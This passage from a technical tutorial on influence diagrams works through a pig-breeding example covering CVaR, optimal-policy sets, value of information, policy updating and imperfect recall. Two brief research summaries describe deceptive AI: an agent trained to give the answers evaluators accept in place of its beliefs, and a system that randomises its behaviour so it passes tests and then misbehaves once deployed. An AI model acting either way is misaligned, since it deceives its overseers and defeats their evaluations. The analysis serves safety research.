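| always | 802.0 | 410.0 |
| direct | 822.7 | 275.5 |
| reverse | 790.3 | 311.5 |

Under "always", 14% of pigs are ill and bring in 200 kroner each. The worst fifth therefore includes some healthy pigs at 900 kroner, which raises its average to 410 kroner. Under "direct", 22.9% of pigs are ill, so the worst fifth contains no healthy pigs, and some of the ill ones have had an injection.

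Suppose the breeder waits for the test result and then maximises the CVaR of the pigs with that result. Among pigs that test positive, more than a fifth will be ill with or without treatment, so an injection only lowers the average of the worst fifth from 300 to 200 kroner. Among pigs that test negative, treatment raises that average from 300 to 516 kroner. The breeder would therefore choose "reverse", whose CVaR for the whole herd is almost 100 kroner lower than that of "always".

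The breeder can no longer choose the best action for each test result separately, because the value of treating one group depends on whether the other is treated. If the breeder leaves the pigs that test negative untreated, treating those that test positive lowers CVaR from 300 to 275.5. If the breeder treats the pigs that test negative, also treating those that test positive raises CVaR from 311.5 to 410, because so few pigs are then ill that the worst fifth includes some healthy ones. The best plan made in advance can therefore differ from the best choice once the test result is known, which is called time inconsistency.

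Some researchers overlooked a related difficulty. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) examines a popular method that adjusts α in each state, since some states may account for most of the worst cases. For a fixed policy, one can compute CVaR correctly by finding the division of the worst cases among the states that gives the lowest average. The method goes wrong when it searches for a policy, because it lets the choice of action vary with the division, while a real policy's actions must be fixed before the worst division is determined.

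Their counterexample has two equally likely states and α = 0.5. In one state the agent receives 10. In the other it chooses between a sure 0 and a gamble that loses 50 with probability 0.4 and wins 100 with probability 0.6. The sure option achieves the best possible CVaR, which is 0, but the method gives 4. Several published claims that the method finds optimal policies were therefore false. Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, construct a problem in which no single policy of the kind the method produces is optimal for every initial α. They recommend training a separate policy for each risk level.

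The result about deterministic policies still holds under CVaR. Hau and colleagues point out that CVaR is convex in the distribution of outcomes, meaning that the CVaR of a mixture is at most the average of the separate CVaRs, weighted as in the mixture. Randomising between deterministic rules therefore cannot give a higher CVaR than the best of them. This holds for each decision when the other rules are fixed, so we can still replace the rules one at a time with deterministic ones without lowering the CVaR.

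Under CVaR, it is no longer safe to remove utilities that no decision can affect. Suppose that, with probability 0.1, a fire before the visit costs the breeder 1000 kroner per pig, without affecting the pig's health or the test. This lowers the expected utility of every policy by 100 kroner, so the ranking by expected utility is unchanged. But under CVaR with α = 0.2, the fire cases make up half of the worst fifth of outcomes. Under "always", the other half now consists entirely of ill pigs that have had an injection, and CVaR falls to 1 krone. "Never" becomes the best of the four rules, with a CVaR of 55.5 kroner.

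Knowing about the fire would also help this breeder, because using "direct" after a fire and "never" otherwise raises CVaR to about 61. The same information would not help a breeder who maximises expected utility. Terho and colleagues warn that information links one can safely delete when maximising expected utility may be needed when maximising CVaR.

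## What optimality leaves undecided

At 100 kroner per injection, "direct" is the breeder's only optimal policy, even when stochastic policies are included. Small changes to the problem can make several policies optimal, either because two options tie in some context or because some context never arises.

### Ties

Let an injection cost c kroner. If the breeder treats with probability p after a positive test and q after a negative one, expected utility is

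EU = 811 + (28.7 − 0.17c)p + (62.3 − 0.83c)q

At c = 28.7/0.17, or about 169 kroner, the first bracket is zero and the second is about −78. The breeder should still leave pigs that test negative untreated, but p can be anything from 0 to 1, because "never", "direct" and every mixture of the two earn 811 kroner per pig. The utility tables contain only money, but someone who minded the animals' suffering would prefer "direct" because it leaves fewer pigs ill at sale.

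This tie is a coincidence, and changing the price by one krone breaks it. Other ties don't depend on the exact price. If two firms sell the same drug at the same price, the breeder has two equally good ways to treat a pig.

### Contexts that never arise

Suppose the manual for the test kit lists a third reading, "void", which never occurs. The table for T gains a column of zeros, and the decision rule gains a row that gives the probability r of treating after a void reading. At 100 kroner, the weights are now as follows.

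| Context | Probability | W, treat | W, leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive | 0.17 | 118.7 | 107.0 |
| negative | 0.83 | 683.3 | 704.0 |
| void | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each weight includes the probability of its context as a factor. A void reading has probability zero, so both of its weights are zero and r has no effect on expected utility. Two of the eight deterministic rules are optimal. Both follow "direct" after the ordinary readings, and they differ only after a void one.

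If a void reading did occur, the breeder's choice would matter. For a pig that is ill with probability x, an injection raises the expected sale price by 70 + 210x kroner, so at a cost of 100 kroner it pays if x is above 1/7. But the tables give 0/0 for the probability of illness after a void reading. If such readings were rare rather than impossible, and equally common among ill and healthy pigs, x would be 0.1 and the breeder should not inject the pig. If they were twice as common among ill pigs, x would be about 0.18 and the breeder should inject it.

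A decision-maker's own choices can also prevent a context from arising. In the three-month problem with full records, Lauritzen and Nilsson find that under an optimal policy the breeder should treat no pigs in month 1, treat in month 2 if both tests so far were positive, and treat in month 3 if the third test is positive or the first two both were. Under this policy, 4 of the 8 rows for month 2 and 24 of the 32 rows for month 3 never arise. The breeder can fill in those 28 rows in any way, so at least 2²⁸, or about 268 million, deterministic policies are optimal.

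### The set of optimal policies

For a single decision, Lauritzen and Nilsson's lemma already gives the whole set of optimal rules, which are those that use only options with the highest W in each context. The number of deterministic optimal rules is the product of the numbers of best options in each context, and the stochastic ones are mixtures of these. With the void reading and an injection at 169 kroner, there are two best options after a positive test, one after a negative test and two after a void reading. This gives four deterministic optimal rules, which form the corners of a square of optimal rules.

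*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that in games where each player has a decision rule, every optimal stochastic combination of rules is a mixture of optimal deterministic ones. So if only one deterministic combination is optimal, no stochastic one can match it. With several decisions, however, a policy made by averaging optimal policies separately at each decision may not be optimal. For example, two drivers who meet on a narrow road are safe if both keep left or both keep right, but if each tosses their own coin to choose a side, they collide half the time.

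### Claims about "the" optimal policy

Papers often refer to "the" optimal policy, π\*. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) justifies this by requiring the maximising operation to always return the same policy when several are optimal. This gives π\* a definite meaning, but the choice among optimal policies is a convention, and a real decision-maker may choose a different one. At 169 kroner, whether "the" optimal policy treats pigs that test positive depends only on the convention.

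*Agent Incentives* instead defines incentives by what all optimal policies have in common. A policy responds to a variable if some intervention on the variable would change the decision, for some values of the noise. The variable has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to it. At 100 kroner, the test result has a response incentive, because "direct" is the only optimal policy. So does the pig's health at the visit, although the breeder never sees it. In the model with ten-sided dice, a healthy pig tests negative on a test roll of 5, but it would test positive on the same roll if someone had made it ill. At 169 kroner, neither variable has a response incentive, because "never" is also optimal and responds to nothing.

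Everitt and colleagues apply the definition to a university that predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. In their diagram, race affects which school a student attends, and the school affects the student's later grades. Gender affects neither the school nor the grades. They call a decision counterfactually unfair if changing a sensitive attribute would have changed the decision, and prove that all optimal policies are counterfactually unfair exactly when the attribute has a response incentive. In this example, race can have a response incentive through its effect on the school, but gender cannot have one.

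This guarantees only that some optimal predictor treats applicants the same regardless of gender, and the university may end up with a different one. If two predictions are equally good for some applicants, a predictor can use gender to choose between them without losing accuracy.

Friedl and colleagues' impossibility result relies on the same kind of freedom. Developers reward an AI system for its answers to questions, but the reward can depend only on what they observe. One possible agent reports its beliefs, and another works out which answers the evaluators would accept. The paper proves that if a training strategy doesn't favor any of the agents that are optimal under every distributional shift, it may produce the second kind, even when every evaluation during training is correct.

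### Which observations matter

All optimal policies have the same expected utility, so one can compare the best attainable utilities without choosing among those policies. An observation is material if removing its information link lowers the best attainable expected utility, and van Merwijk and colleagues define its value of information as the size of the drop. The pig test is material at 100 kroner, where its value is the 11.7 kroner calculated earlier. At 169 kroner the best policies with and without the test both earn 811, so the test is immaterial, even though one optimal policy, "direct", uses it.

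An observation is material exactly when no optimal policy ignores it. If an optimal policy ignores the observation, that policy is still available after the link from the observation to the decision is removed, so the maximum expected utility does not fall. Conversely, if removing the link does not lower the maximum expected utility, the best policy without the link is also optimal with it, and that policy ignores the observation.

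*What You Earn from What You Learn* (Berker, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) measures information by the ratio of the best expected payoff with it to the best without it, and takes the largest value over all nonnegative payoffs. This gives what an observation could be worth, rather than its worth under one set of payoffs. For the breeder's actual payoffs the ratio is only 822.7/811, or about 1.014. With other payoffs, a test with two results could double what the breeder earns, but not more than double it. Without the test, the breeder can always act as if it had given the result that contributes more to the expected payoff with the test, and this secures at least half of that payoff. Considering all payoffs makes computation harder. In larger problems with perfect recall, deciding whether perfect information reaches a given ratio is NP-complete.

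A test based on d-separation can show, without using any numbers, that an observation is worthless. An observation is nonrequisite if the decision and the other observations together d-separate it from every utility variable downstream of the decision. Otherwise it is requisite.

Suppose the vet's assistant writes down the test result, gets it wrong one time in ten, and gives the breeder the note. This adds the arrows T → N and N → D to the diagram. If the breeder also sees the test, the note is nonrequisite, because T and D block every path from N to the utilities. The test is requisite, because the path T ← H₁ → H₂ → U₂ stays open. The note's value therefore depends on which other observations are available. It is worth about 8.5 kroner per pig to a breeder who sees only the note, and nothing to one who also sees the test.

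If an observation is nonrequisite, at least one optimal policy ignores it. Once the breeder knows the test result, the note does not affect the expected utility of either option, so it does not change which option is best. Another optimal policy may use the note, but only where the options tie or in contexts that are never reached. At 169 kroner, one optimal policy is to treat a pig only if the test and the note are both positive. At 100 kroner, no optimal policy uses the note.

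The proof of this result in *Agent Incentives* has a small gap involving contexts of probability zero. It starts from any optimal policy, picks any value of the nonrequisite observation that has positive probability, and defines a new policy that always acts as the old one would on seeing that value. If the assistant never makes mistakes, a positive test with a negative note cannot occur, so an optimal policy may leave the pig in that context. If we then pick the negative note, the new policy leaves every pig and earns 811 kroner instead of 822.7. The theorem is still true, and we can repair the proof by picking, for each test result, a value of the note that can occur with it.

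The error-free note also shows why "nonrequisite" is more useful than "immaterial" for simplifying a diagram. The test and the note are each immaterial because the breeder can do without either one if the other is there, but removing both costs 11.7 kroner. With one decision, it is safe to remove all nonrequisite observations together. Nilsson and Lauritzen (2013), in *Evaluating Influence Diagrams using LIMIDs*, describe the diagram that remains when no more nonrequisite links can be removed, and say that each starting diagram leads to only one. Dropping the note reduces the breeder's deterministic rules from 16 to 4.

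A requisite observation may still be worthless for particular numbers in the tables. The pig test, for example, is worthless when an injection costs 200 kroner. No better graphical test exists for a single decision, because some choice of tables makes a requisite observation material whenever the decision can affect utility. Carey, Lee and Evans (2024) review this result in *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems*.

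In the simplest such tables, the observation is a fair coin and utility is 1 for naming the side it shows, so seeing the coin raises expected utility from 0.5 to 1. If the observation is connected to utility only through a collider, the construction works like a code with two coins, a key and a message. The observation is the key, and the collider tells the decision-maker whether the two coins match. Utility is 1 for naming the message. The key alone carries no information about the message, but knowing also whether the coins match reveals it.

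Carey and colleagues also give a safety application. If an overseer's corrective instruction does not reach an AI system's decision through any material observation, some optimal policy ignores the instruction. Another optimal policy may obey it, but the objective gives no reason to expect that one.

### Best in every context

A stricter standard than optimality requires a rule to be best in every context, including those that are never reached. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) calls a strategy subgame-perfect if it is optimal in every subgame, a part of a game that is itself a game. A strategy can be optimal for the whole game and still prescribe bad moves in some subgames.

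Lauritzen and Nilsson's best policy with full records is an example, if we apply its wording to every row. Suppose a pig tests positive in months 1 and 2, receives an injection both times, the first by mistake, and then tests negative. The policy prescribes a third injection because the first two tests were positive. But the probability that this pig is ill at the third visit is only 0.132, so the injection is worth about 98 kroner and costs 100. Without the mistaken injection, the probability would be 0.159 and the third injection would be worth about 103 kroner, so prescribing it would be right. The policy never reaches the row with the mistaken injection, so the wrong decision there doesn't affect its expected utility of 729 kroner.

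Correcting that row doesn't require adding anything to the model. Full records contain everything that influenced the earlier decisions, so the probability of illness in the row is the same under every policy that reaches it. With partial memory, that probability can differ between policies.

In a version with two visits, the breeder tests the pigs only at the first and sells them the month after the second. At the second visit, the breeder can see a mark on any pig already injected. The best policy is to treat no pigs at the first visit and all of them at the second. No pig is marked under this policy, and whether to inject a marked pig again would depend on how it got the mark. If mistaken injections fall on pigs at random, a marked pig is ill with probability 0.14, and another injection is worth 99.4 kroner, slightly less than it costs. If mistaken injections happen only after positive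 tests, the probability is 0.29 and another injection is worth about 131 kroner, more than it costs.

Trembling-hand perfection handles such contexts by adding mistakes to the problem. Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2021), in *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams*, give every option in every context a small minimum probability, solve the altered problem, and let the minimums shrink to zero. A policy is trembling-hand perfect if it is the limit of these solutions for at least one way of shrinking the minimums. Both treatments of the marked pig therefore qualify, since the minimum probability of a mistaken injection can be equal after both test results or much larger after a positive one. To choose between them, the modeller must specify which mistakes are more likely.

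Mistakes by the breeder cannot produce a void reading, because no policy gives it positive probability. Here the modeller has to supply the missing probability of illness directly, or say how void readings would arise. A decision tree may already include such a probability. Huntley and Troffaes (2012), in *Identifying subtree perfectness in decision trees*, construct a tree in which an event has probability zero but the probabilities of what follows it are given. Two strategies each have an expected utility of 1.2. After that event, one would be worth 1.2 and the other 1, so maximising expected utility at the start does not rule out the worse one. They find that expected utility has this defect only when an event has probability zero, while almost every other choice criterion can have it in other cases too. Berker and colleagues delete chance outcomes with probability zero, since this changes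 no expected payoff.

If the model is right and the breeder carries out the plan without error, the stricter standard adds nothing to expected utility. It protects against mistakes and against zeros in the tables that should have been small positive numbers. In games it can also change the outcome. Hammond and colleagues describe two taxis that park in turn outside an expensive or a cheap hotel. If the second always parks at the expensive one, the first does best at the cheap one, and neither can gain by changing its policy alone. But if the first parked at the expensive hotel, the second would earn 3 at the cheap hotel and only 2 at the expensive one. The second taxi's policy therefore contains an empty threat, which is never tested because it keeps the first taxi away from the expensive hotel. Subgame perfection excludes that policy, but it does not break the breeder's tie at 169 kroner,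 where treating and leaving are both best after a positive test.

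## Several decisions: local and global optima, and how optima are found

The breeder can fill in each row of the decision rule separately when there is only one decision, but with several decisions, the best entry in one rule can depend on the other rules. Someone who improves the rules one at a time may then find no further improvement while still far from the best policy.

Suppose a team makes two decisions, A and B, in separate rooms. Each is a choice between 0 and 1, and neither room learns what the other chose. The team earns 2 if both choose 1, 1 if both choose 0, and nothing if they differ. If A is 1 with probability a and B is 1 with probability b, expected utility is

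EU = 2ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

"Both 0" earns 1. Changing the rule for A alone can only lower this, because B is still 0, and the same holds for changing the rule for B alone. "Both 0" is therefore locally optimal by Lauritzen and Nilsson's definition, meaning that no change to a single decision rule raises expected utility while the other rules stay fixed. An optimal policy, here "both 1", is also called globally optimal. The regret of "both 0" is 1.

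"Local" refers to changing one rule at a time, not to making small changes. Suppose each room chooses 1 with probability 1/3. Expected utility is then 2/3, and changing only one room's rule can't raise it, because 0 and 1 both give 2/3 against the other room's rule. This policy is therefore locally optimal too, even though raising both probabilities slightly would improve it.

### A trap that survives an information link

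Now suppose room B sees what room A chose, which adds the arrow A → B. The rule for B has two rows, one for each value of A, and the best rule is to copy A. The team can still get stuck at a local optimum. Suppose A is always 0 and the rule for B is to choose 0 whatever A is. Changing the rule for A alone earns nothing, because B is still 0. Changing the rule for B alone does not help either, because 0 is already the best choice when A is 0, and the row for A = 1 is never used. The policy is locally optimal only because its bad row, the one for A = 1, belongs to a context of probability zero.

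The link lets the team leave this local optimum by changing one rule at a time, without ever lowering the payoff. Switching B to copying A leaves the payoff unchanged, and then switching A to 1 raises it to 2. But a team that changes a rule only when the change immediately raises the payoff will never make the first switch.

The link does not change the best attainable expected utility, which is 2 with or without it. Van Merwijk and colleagues use the same graph to show a limit of their test for valuable observations. They prove that, in a soluble diagram (defined below), a link from a chance variable can have value for some choice of tables exactly when it remains after nonrequisite links are repeatedly removed. The link from A to B also remains, but it is worthless under any tables, because the team can fix the best value of A in advance, and observing A then gives room B no new information.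 The link does affect how easily a search can find the optimum.

### Updating one rule at a time

Lauritzen and Nilsson search for good policies (their term for decision rules) with a method they call single policy updating.

1. Start with any policy.
2. Choose a decision, delete its rule, and treat the rules at all the other decisions as fixed tables.
3. In each context, compute the weight of every option, as in a problem with one decision, and let the new rule pick an option with the highest weight.
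4. Go on to the next decision. When every decision has had its turn, one cycle is complete. Stop when a whole cycle leaves expected utility unchanged.

No step can lower expected utility. Since there are finitely many deterministic policies, the method stops after finitely many cycles, and the policy it stops at is locally optimal.

Computing the weights does not require the full joint distribution. Lauritzen and Nilsson arrange the variables in small overlapping groups and pass partial sums between neighbouring groups. After updating the rule for month 3 in the pig problem, they recompute only the sums on the path to month 2. If the breeder keeps no records, the groups stay the same size however many months the problem covers. With full records, one group must contain every test and treatment, so its table grows exponentially with the number of months.

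### The breeder's three visits

In the version without records, Lauritzen and Nilsson start from coin tosses and update the last month first.

| Step | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | coin toss | coin toss | coin toss | 644 |
| update month 3 | coin toss | coin toss | direct | 667 |
| update month 2 | coin toss | direct | direct | 690 |
| update month 1 | never | direct | direct | 727 |

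A second cycle changes nothing. The result is also globally optimal, as they confirm by working through the 64 deterministic policies.

The months get different rules because an early injection is worth less than a late one. In month 3, as in the one-visit problem, an injection pays if the pig's probability of illness, x, is above 1/7. After two months in which a coin toss decides each injection, x is 0.74 for a pig that tests positive and 0.07 for one that tests negative, so the best rule is "direct".

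In month 2, the breeder has to value health at the next visit rather than at sale. If the rule for month 3 is "direct", a pig that is healthy at the third visit will bring in 857 kroner on average and an ill one 514, after paying for any injection that month. The difference is only 343 kroner, compared with 700 at sale, because some ill pigs recover and some healthy ones fall ill before then. An injection in month 2 is therefore worth 34.3 + 102.9x kroner, and x must be above 0.64 for it to pay. When the method updates this rule, a positive test gives x = 0.67, so treatment only just pays. In month 1, an injection is worth only 20.4 + 61.1x kroner. That is less than 82 kroner even for a pig that is certainly ill, so the best rule is "never".

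In the version with full records, Lauritzen and Nilsson's rule for month 3 appears to contain a mistake. Their rule is to treat if the third test is positive or if the first two both were. With their own numbers, the printed policy earns about 726 kroner, less than the breeder can earn without any records. The optimal policy earns 729 kroner. It keeps their rules for the first two months but treats in month 3 if the second or third test is positive.

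The two rules differ for pigs that test negative, then positive, then negative. Such a pig has had no injection and is ill at the third visit with probability 0.32, so treating it is worth about 138 kroner. Records help by letting the breeder postpone treatment. After a negative and then a positive test, it is better to wait a month and then treat the pig whatever the third result.

### When updating is certain to find the best policy

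The order of updates, the starting policy and the shape of the diagram all matter. Suppose we add a policy node to every decision. The diagram is soluble if we can order its decisions D¹, …, Dⁿ so that each Dⁱ, together with its observations, d-separates the policy nodes of all earlier decisions from the utility variables downstream of Dⁱ. Once we know what the decision-maker sees and does at Dⁱ, knowing the earlier decision rules then gives us no further information about the utilities that Dⁱ can affect.

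The team without the link fails this test in either order. If B comes last, the path Π_A → A → U is active given B, and if A comes last, the path Π_B → B → U is active given A. With the link, A is observed before B is chosen, and conditioning on A blocks the first path, so the diagram is soluble with A first and B last.

Lauritzen and Nilsson prove that one cycle of updating finds a globally optimal policy under these conditions:

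- The diagram is soluble.
- The starting policy gives every option a positive probability in every context, as coin tosses do.
- The updates go through the order backwards, from Dⁿ to D¹.

The proof uses the fact that earlier rules cannot change which option is best in a row of weights at the last decision. They can change how often each context arises, which multiplies the relevant weights in its row by a common factor. A rule that is best when earlier decisions are made by coin toss is therefore best whatever the earlier rules are. The exception is a row whose factor is zero, because all its weights are then zero and the update can set the row to anything. This is why the starting policy has to reach every context it can. Once the last decision has its rule, we can treat it as a chance variable and repeat the argument for the decision before it.

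For the team with the link, if A starts as a coin toss, updating B first produces the rule "copy A", and updating A then produces 1. If the team instead starts at the deterministic trap, where A is always 0, the update for B may leave the bad row unchanged. Lauritzen and Nilsson point out that, for the same reason, deterministic starting policies make two earlier results by Zhang, Qi and Poole inaccurate.

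Updating decisions in the wrong order can also miss the global optimum. Suppose the team loses 2 when A is 1 and B is 0, with the other payoffs unchanged. If the policies start as coin tosses and A is updated first, choosing 1 earns 2 or −2 with equal probability, an average of 0, while choosing 0 earns an average of 0.5. So A becomes 0. B's choice for A = 1 then no longer affects the expected payoff, so B may choose 0 there. If it does, the team is stuck at 1, whereas updating B first would have led to 2.

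Perfect recall makes every diagram soluble, because once the earlier choices and observations are known, the earlier rules give no further information about anything else. A diagram can also be soluble without perfect recall. If a perfect test showed the breeder the pig's true health at every visit, past injections could affect the future only through the pig's current health, so the diagram would be soluble even if the breeder kept no records.

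The actual pig problem, in which no records are kept, is not soluble. Given only the third test and the third injection, the path from the policy node of month 2 through the injection to the pig's later health and its price is active. The probability that a pig with a positive test in month 3 is ill therefore depends on the earlier policy. It is 0.74 if coin tosses decided the injections in the first two months and 0.77 under the best policy. Updating still found the global optimum, so the conditions are sufficient but not necessary for finding it.

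Lauritzen and Nilsson also use solubility to check a policy in a problem that is not soluble. They suppose that the breeder also knows, at each visit, the previous month's true health, test result and treatment. This enlarged problem is soluble, and its best policy earns 732 kroner. Extra information cannot lower the optimum, so no policy without records can earn more than 732 kroner, and the policy found by updating, which earns 727, is at most 5 kroner below the optimum. This bound could be found even if there were too many policies to list.

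Removing nonrequisite links before testing for solubility also helps, because it can make an insoluble diagram soluble and never does the reverse.

### How far short a local optimum can fall

Mauá and colleagues give a small problem where policy updating misses the optimum even when it starts with each decision made by a coin toss. A dispatcher decides separately whether to send each of three fire crews to an accident. Each crew sent costs 1, and the operation earns a reward of 3.5 if all three go and nothing otherwise. The net payoff is therefore 0.5 for sending everyone and 0 for sending no one.

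If the other two crews each go with probability one half, sending the remaining crew leads to success a quarter of the time. The expected reward is 0.875, less than the cost of 1, so the first update keeps that crew at home, and the later updates keep the others at home too. The same start would have led to sending all three crews if the reward were above 4. At the actual reward of 3.5, starting each crew at a probability of 0.54 or more would also lead to sending all three, since 3.5 × 0.54² is just above 1. Trying several starting policies can therefore be worthwhile in an insoluble problem.

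To see how common such failures are, Mauá and colleagues ran single policy updating on random problems in which a chain of decisions, each made without observations, acts on a changing state. Most results were within 10% of the optimum. But with ten decisions and 20 values per variable, the result was at least 10% below the optimum in a quarter of the problems, and the worst errors across the experiments reached 70%. Because the problems had random tables, these results are weak evidence of how often the method would fail on problems modelled for practical use.

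### Why the search is hard

For diagrams with a simple enough graph, computing the expected utility of a given policy is quick, but finding the best policy can still be hard. Mauá and colleagues prove that deciding whether some policy exceeds a given expected utility is NP-complete for diagrams that have no loops, even ignoring arrow directions, a treewidth of two (treewidth measures how far a graph is from being a tree), and variables with at most three values. The proof translates a known hard problem, splitting a list of numbers into two groups with equal totals, into a diagram with the same graph as the urn game described earlier. The urn game itself can be easy because its tables are especially simple.

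If variables may have any number of values, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a policy within a fixed factor of the optimum unless P = NP, even when the treewidth is bounded. If both the treewidth and the number of values are bounded, the longer 2011 version by Mauá and colleagues gives a method that comes as close to the optimum as one likes, in time polynomial in the size of the problem and the inverse of the permitted error.

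Perfect recall removes the danger of local optima but makes the decision rules enormous. If the pig problem went on for a year, a breeder with full records would face 2²³ contexts, or over 8 million, in month 12. A modeller who drops the records gets small rules, but they are hard to optimise together.

Working out how much memory could be worth can be harder still. Berker and colleagues apply their payoff ratio to memory as well as to observations. They prove that it is Σ₂ᵖ-complete to decide whether, for some choice of nonnegative payoffs, perfect recall would raise the best expected payoff by at least a given factor. The class Σ₂ᵖ contains NP, and most theorists believe it is larger. If it is, a single call to a solver for NP problems cannot settle the question.

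### Exact methods

*Solving Decision Problems with Limited Information* (Maua and Campos, 2011) presented an algorithm that finds a global optimum without assuming perfect recall. The algorithm builds policies piece by piece and discards a partial policy as soon as another is at least as good however the remaining decisions are made.

In the fire crew example, after considering crews 1 and 2, the dispatcher has these possibilities, before counting the cost of crew 3.

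| Crews 1 and 2 | If crew 3 goes | If crew 3 stays |
|---|---|---|
| both go | 1.5 | −2 |
| one goes | −1 | −1 |
| both stay | 0 | 0 |

Sending exactly one of the first two crews is worse than sending neither, whatever crew 3 does, so the algorithm can discard the two options that do this. It must keep the option of sending both, although that looks bad if crew 3 stays. Adding crew 3 and its cost then gives 0.5 for sending all three, which single policy updating missed. In the worst case the algorithm can discard nothing, and the amount of computation grows exponentially. But it handled random problems with up to 150 variables and 10⁶⁴ policies, and Mauá and colleagues found it orders of magnitude faster than an earlier exact method.

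Another approach uses general-purpose software for integer programming, which maximises a linear expression when some unknowns must be whole numbers. Terho and colleagues use one unknown for each option in each context, equal to 1 if the rule picks that option and 0 if not. The unknowns for each context must add up to 1. Further unknowns represent combinations of choices and observations, and each can be positive only if the rules pick every choice in its combination.

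An older formulation, Decision Programming, has one such unknown for every full assignment of the chance and decision variables. Terho and colleagues instead use one unknown for all assignments that agree on the decisions and the observed chance variables. For the breeder's single visit, this leaves four unknowns, whose coefficients are the four weights in the earlier table. For three visits without records, it leaves 64 unknowns instead of 1,024. The solver computes upper limits for groups of policies and discards the groups that cannot beat the best policy found so far. When it finishes, it has proved that its answer is globally optimal.

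They compared their formulation with Decision Programming and with a third formulation based on junction trees, which group variables and are also used in single policy updating. In one test, an operator chooses how to inspect a turbine and then how to maintain it. Nine continuous quantities, such as the turbine's condition, each have to be divided into a few levels. The table gives the average time in seconds for 50 random instances, each limited to an hour and 16 GB of memory. Each average covers only the instances that the method solved.

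| Levels per quantity | New formulation | Junction tree | Decision Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.38 | 6.07 |
| 3 | 2.64 | 42.2 | none solved |
| 4 | 49.5 | 758 (10 solved) | none solved |
| 5 | 303 | none solved | none solved |
| 6 | 1,111 | none solved | none solved |

The advantage depends on the structure of the problem. In a second experiment, an oil prospector orders up to eight geological tests at once and then decides whether to drill. The new formulation solved all instances with seven tests, in 107 seconds on average, but ran out of memory with eight. The other two formulations solved none with more than six. If the prospector instead orders the tests one after another and sees each result before ordering the next, the junction-tree formulation is faster. The junction-tree formulation also does very well on problems that repeat the same pattern over time, such as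 the pig problem.

Software packages can differ in the kind of optimum they return, so users may want to check. According to Terho and colleagues, GeNIe assumes perfect recall. Hugin, by default, improves one rule at a time until no single change helps, so in some limited-memory problems its answer may be only locally optimal.

### One rule used at several points

So far each decision has had a rule of its own. An absent-minded decision-maker, like the driver who could not tell two exits apart, has to use one rule at several points. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, give an example with three points that look the same. At each one, the agent can continue or exit. Exiting at either of the first two earns 0, exiting at the third earns 10, and continuing past all three earns 1. If the agent continues with probability c, expected utility is

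EU = 10c²(1 − c) + c³ = 10c² − 9c³

The slope, 20c − 27c², is zero at c = 20/27, where expected utility is 4000/2187, or about 1.83. The best deterministic rule is to always continue, which gives an expected utility of 1.

With a separate rule for each decision, the agent could continue twice, exit at the third point and earn 10. The argument for a deterministic optimum requires expected utility to be linear in each rule, so it fails when the three rules must be equal, because expected utility then contains powers of c.

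The definition of a local optimum also needs adjusting. Tewolde and colleagues call a rule a CDT equilibrium, after causal decision theory, if the agent cannot gain by deviating from it on only one occasion. Such a rule satisfies the standard first-order condition for a maximum, so gradient methods can find it. The best rule is always a CDT equilibrium, but very bad rules can be too. For example, always exiting gives a payoff of 0, the lowest possible, but the agent gains nothing by continuing once if it will exit at the next point.

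A breeder who could not tell the pig's age would have a milder form of the same problem. The best of this breeder's four deterministic rules is to use "direct" every month. Lauritzen and Nilsson report that this earns 718 kroner, 9 less than the best policy for a breeder who knows the age.

Tewolde and colleagues study such problems partly because developers test AI systems in simulation. If a system cannot tell a test from real use, it has to apply the same rule to both. Their example fits a system that is deployed only if it behaves well in two tests, and then earns 10 for misbehaving or 1 for behaving. Its best rule is to behave with probability 20/27 each time. Under this rule, it has a 55% chance of passing both tests and a 14% chance of being deployed and then misbehaving. If it could recognise the tests, it would pass them and always misbehave afterwards.

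The experiments used 61 purpose-built test problems, some about simulation, some about searching for suitable candidates while forgetting the unsuitable ones, and some random. The largest have over 20 million nodes when written as decision trees. The experiments compared Gurobi, a commercial solver that guarantees a global optimum if it finishes, with methods that look only for first-order solutions. One of these, regret matching, keeps a running total for each option of how much better it would have done than the current rule, and chooses options in proportion to their positive totals. A variant called RM⁺ resets negative totals to zero. Most runs had a limit of four hours.

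| Method | Finished | Found the best value of any method |
|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | 27.9% | 36.1% |
| gradient descent | 72.1% | 44.3% |
| AMSGrad, an adaptive gradient method | 98.4% | 60.7% |
| RM⁺ | 90.2% | 70.5% |

Tewolde and colleagues conclude that regret matching consistently outperforms the usual gradient methods, often by orders of magnitude. The table supports this for plain gradient descent. AMSGrad finished more often than RM⁺, but only after the experimenters tried 27 settings on each problem and kept the best, whereas RM⁺ has no settings to tune.

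Unlike Gurobi, the first-order methods may finish at a rule that is far from optimal. In the cases the paper lists where Gurobi proved the optimum, the other methods also found it, but those problems were small. On a random problem with 42,000 nodes, Gurobi ran out of time with a policy worth 0.69, while gradient descent typically reached 0.55 and RM⁺ 0.65. The paper also constructs a problem in which gradient descent and regret matching both end at a rule arbitrarily worse than the best one.

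## When something in the world responds to the policy itself

The policy-invariance theorem assumes that a policy affects the world only through the decisions it produces. In the factorisation, π appears only in the decision's own factor. This assumption holds for pigs and test kits, which do not react to a breeder's plans, but it may fail for a buyer, who might react to them.

Suppose a buyer talks to the breeder before the visit and correctly judges which rule the breeder will follow. If the rule never calls for the drug, the buyer pays a premium of 20 kroner per pig. The buyer doesn't check individual pigs, so no arrow runs from D to the premium. The premium has probability 1 under "never" and 0 under the other three deterministic rules, although the theorem implies that, without such an arrow, its probability should be the same under every policy. "Never" now earns 811 + 20 = 831 kroner,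 more than the 822.7 from "direct".

### Newcomb's problem

The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed in print in 1969. A transparent box holds 1,000 dollars, and an opaque box holds either 1,000,000 dollars or nothing. An agent may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already guessed the choice and put the million in the opaque box only if it expected the agent to one-box. Its guesses are right 99% of the time for both one-boxers and two-boxers.

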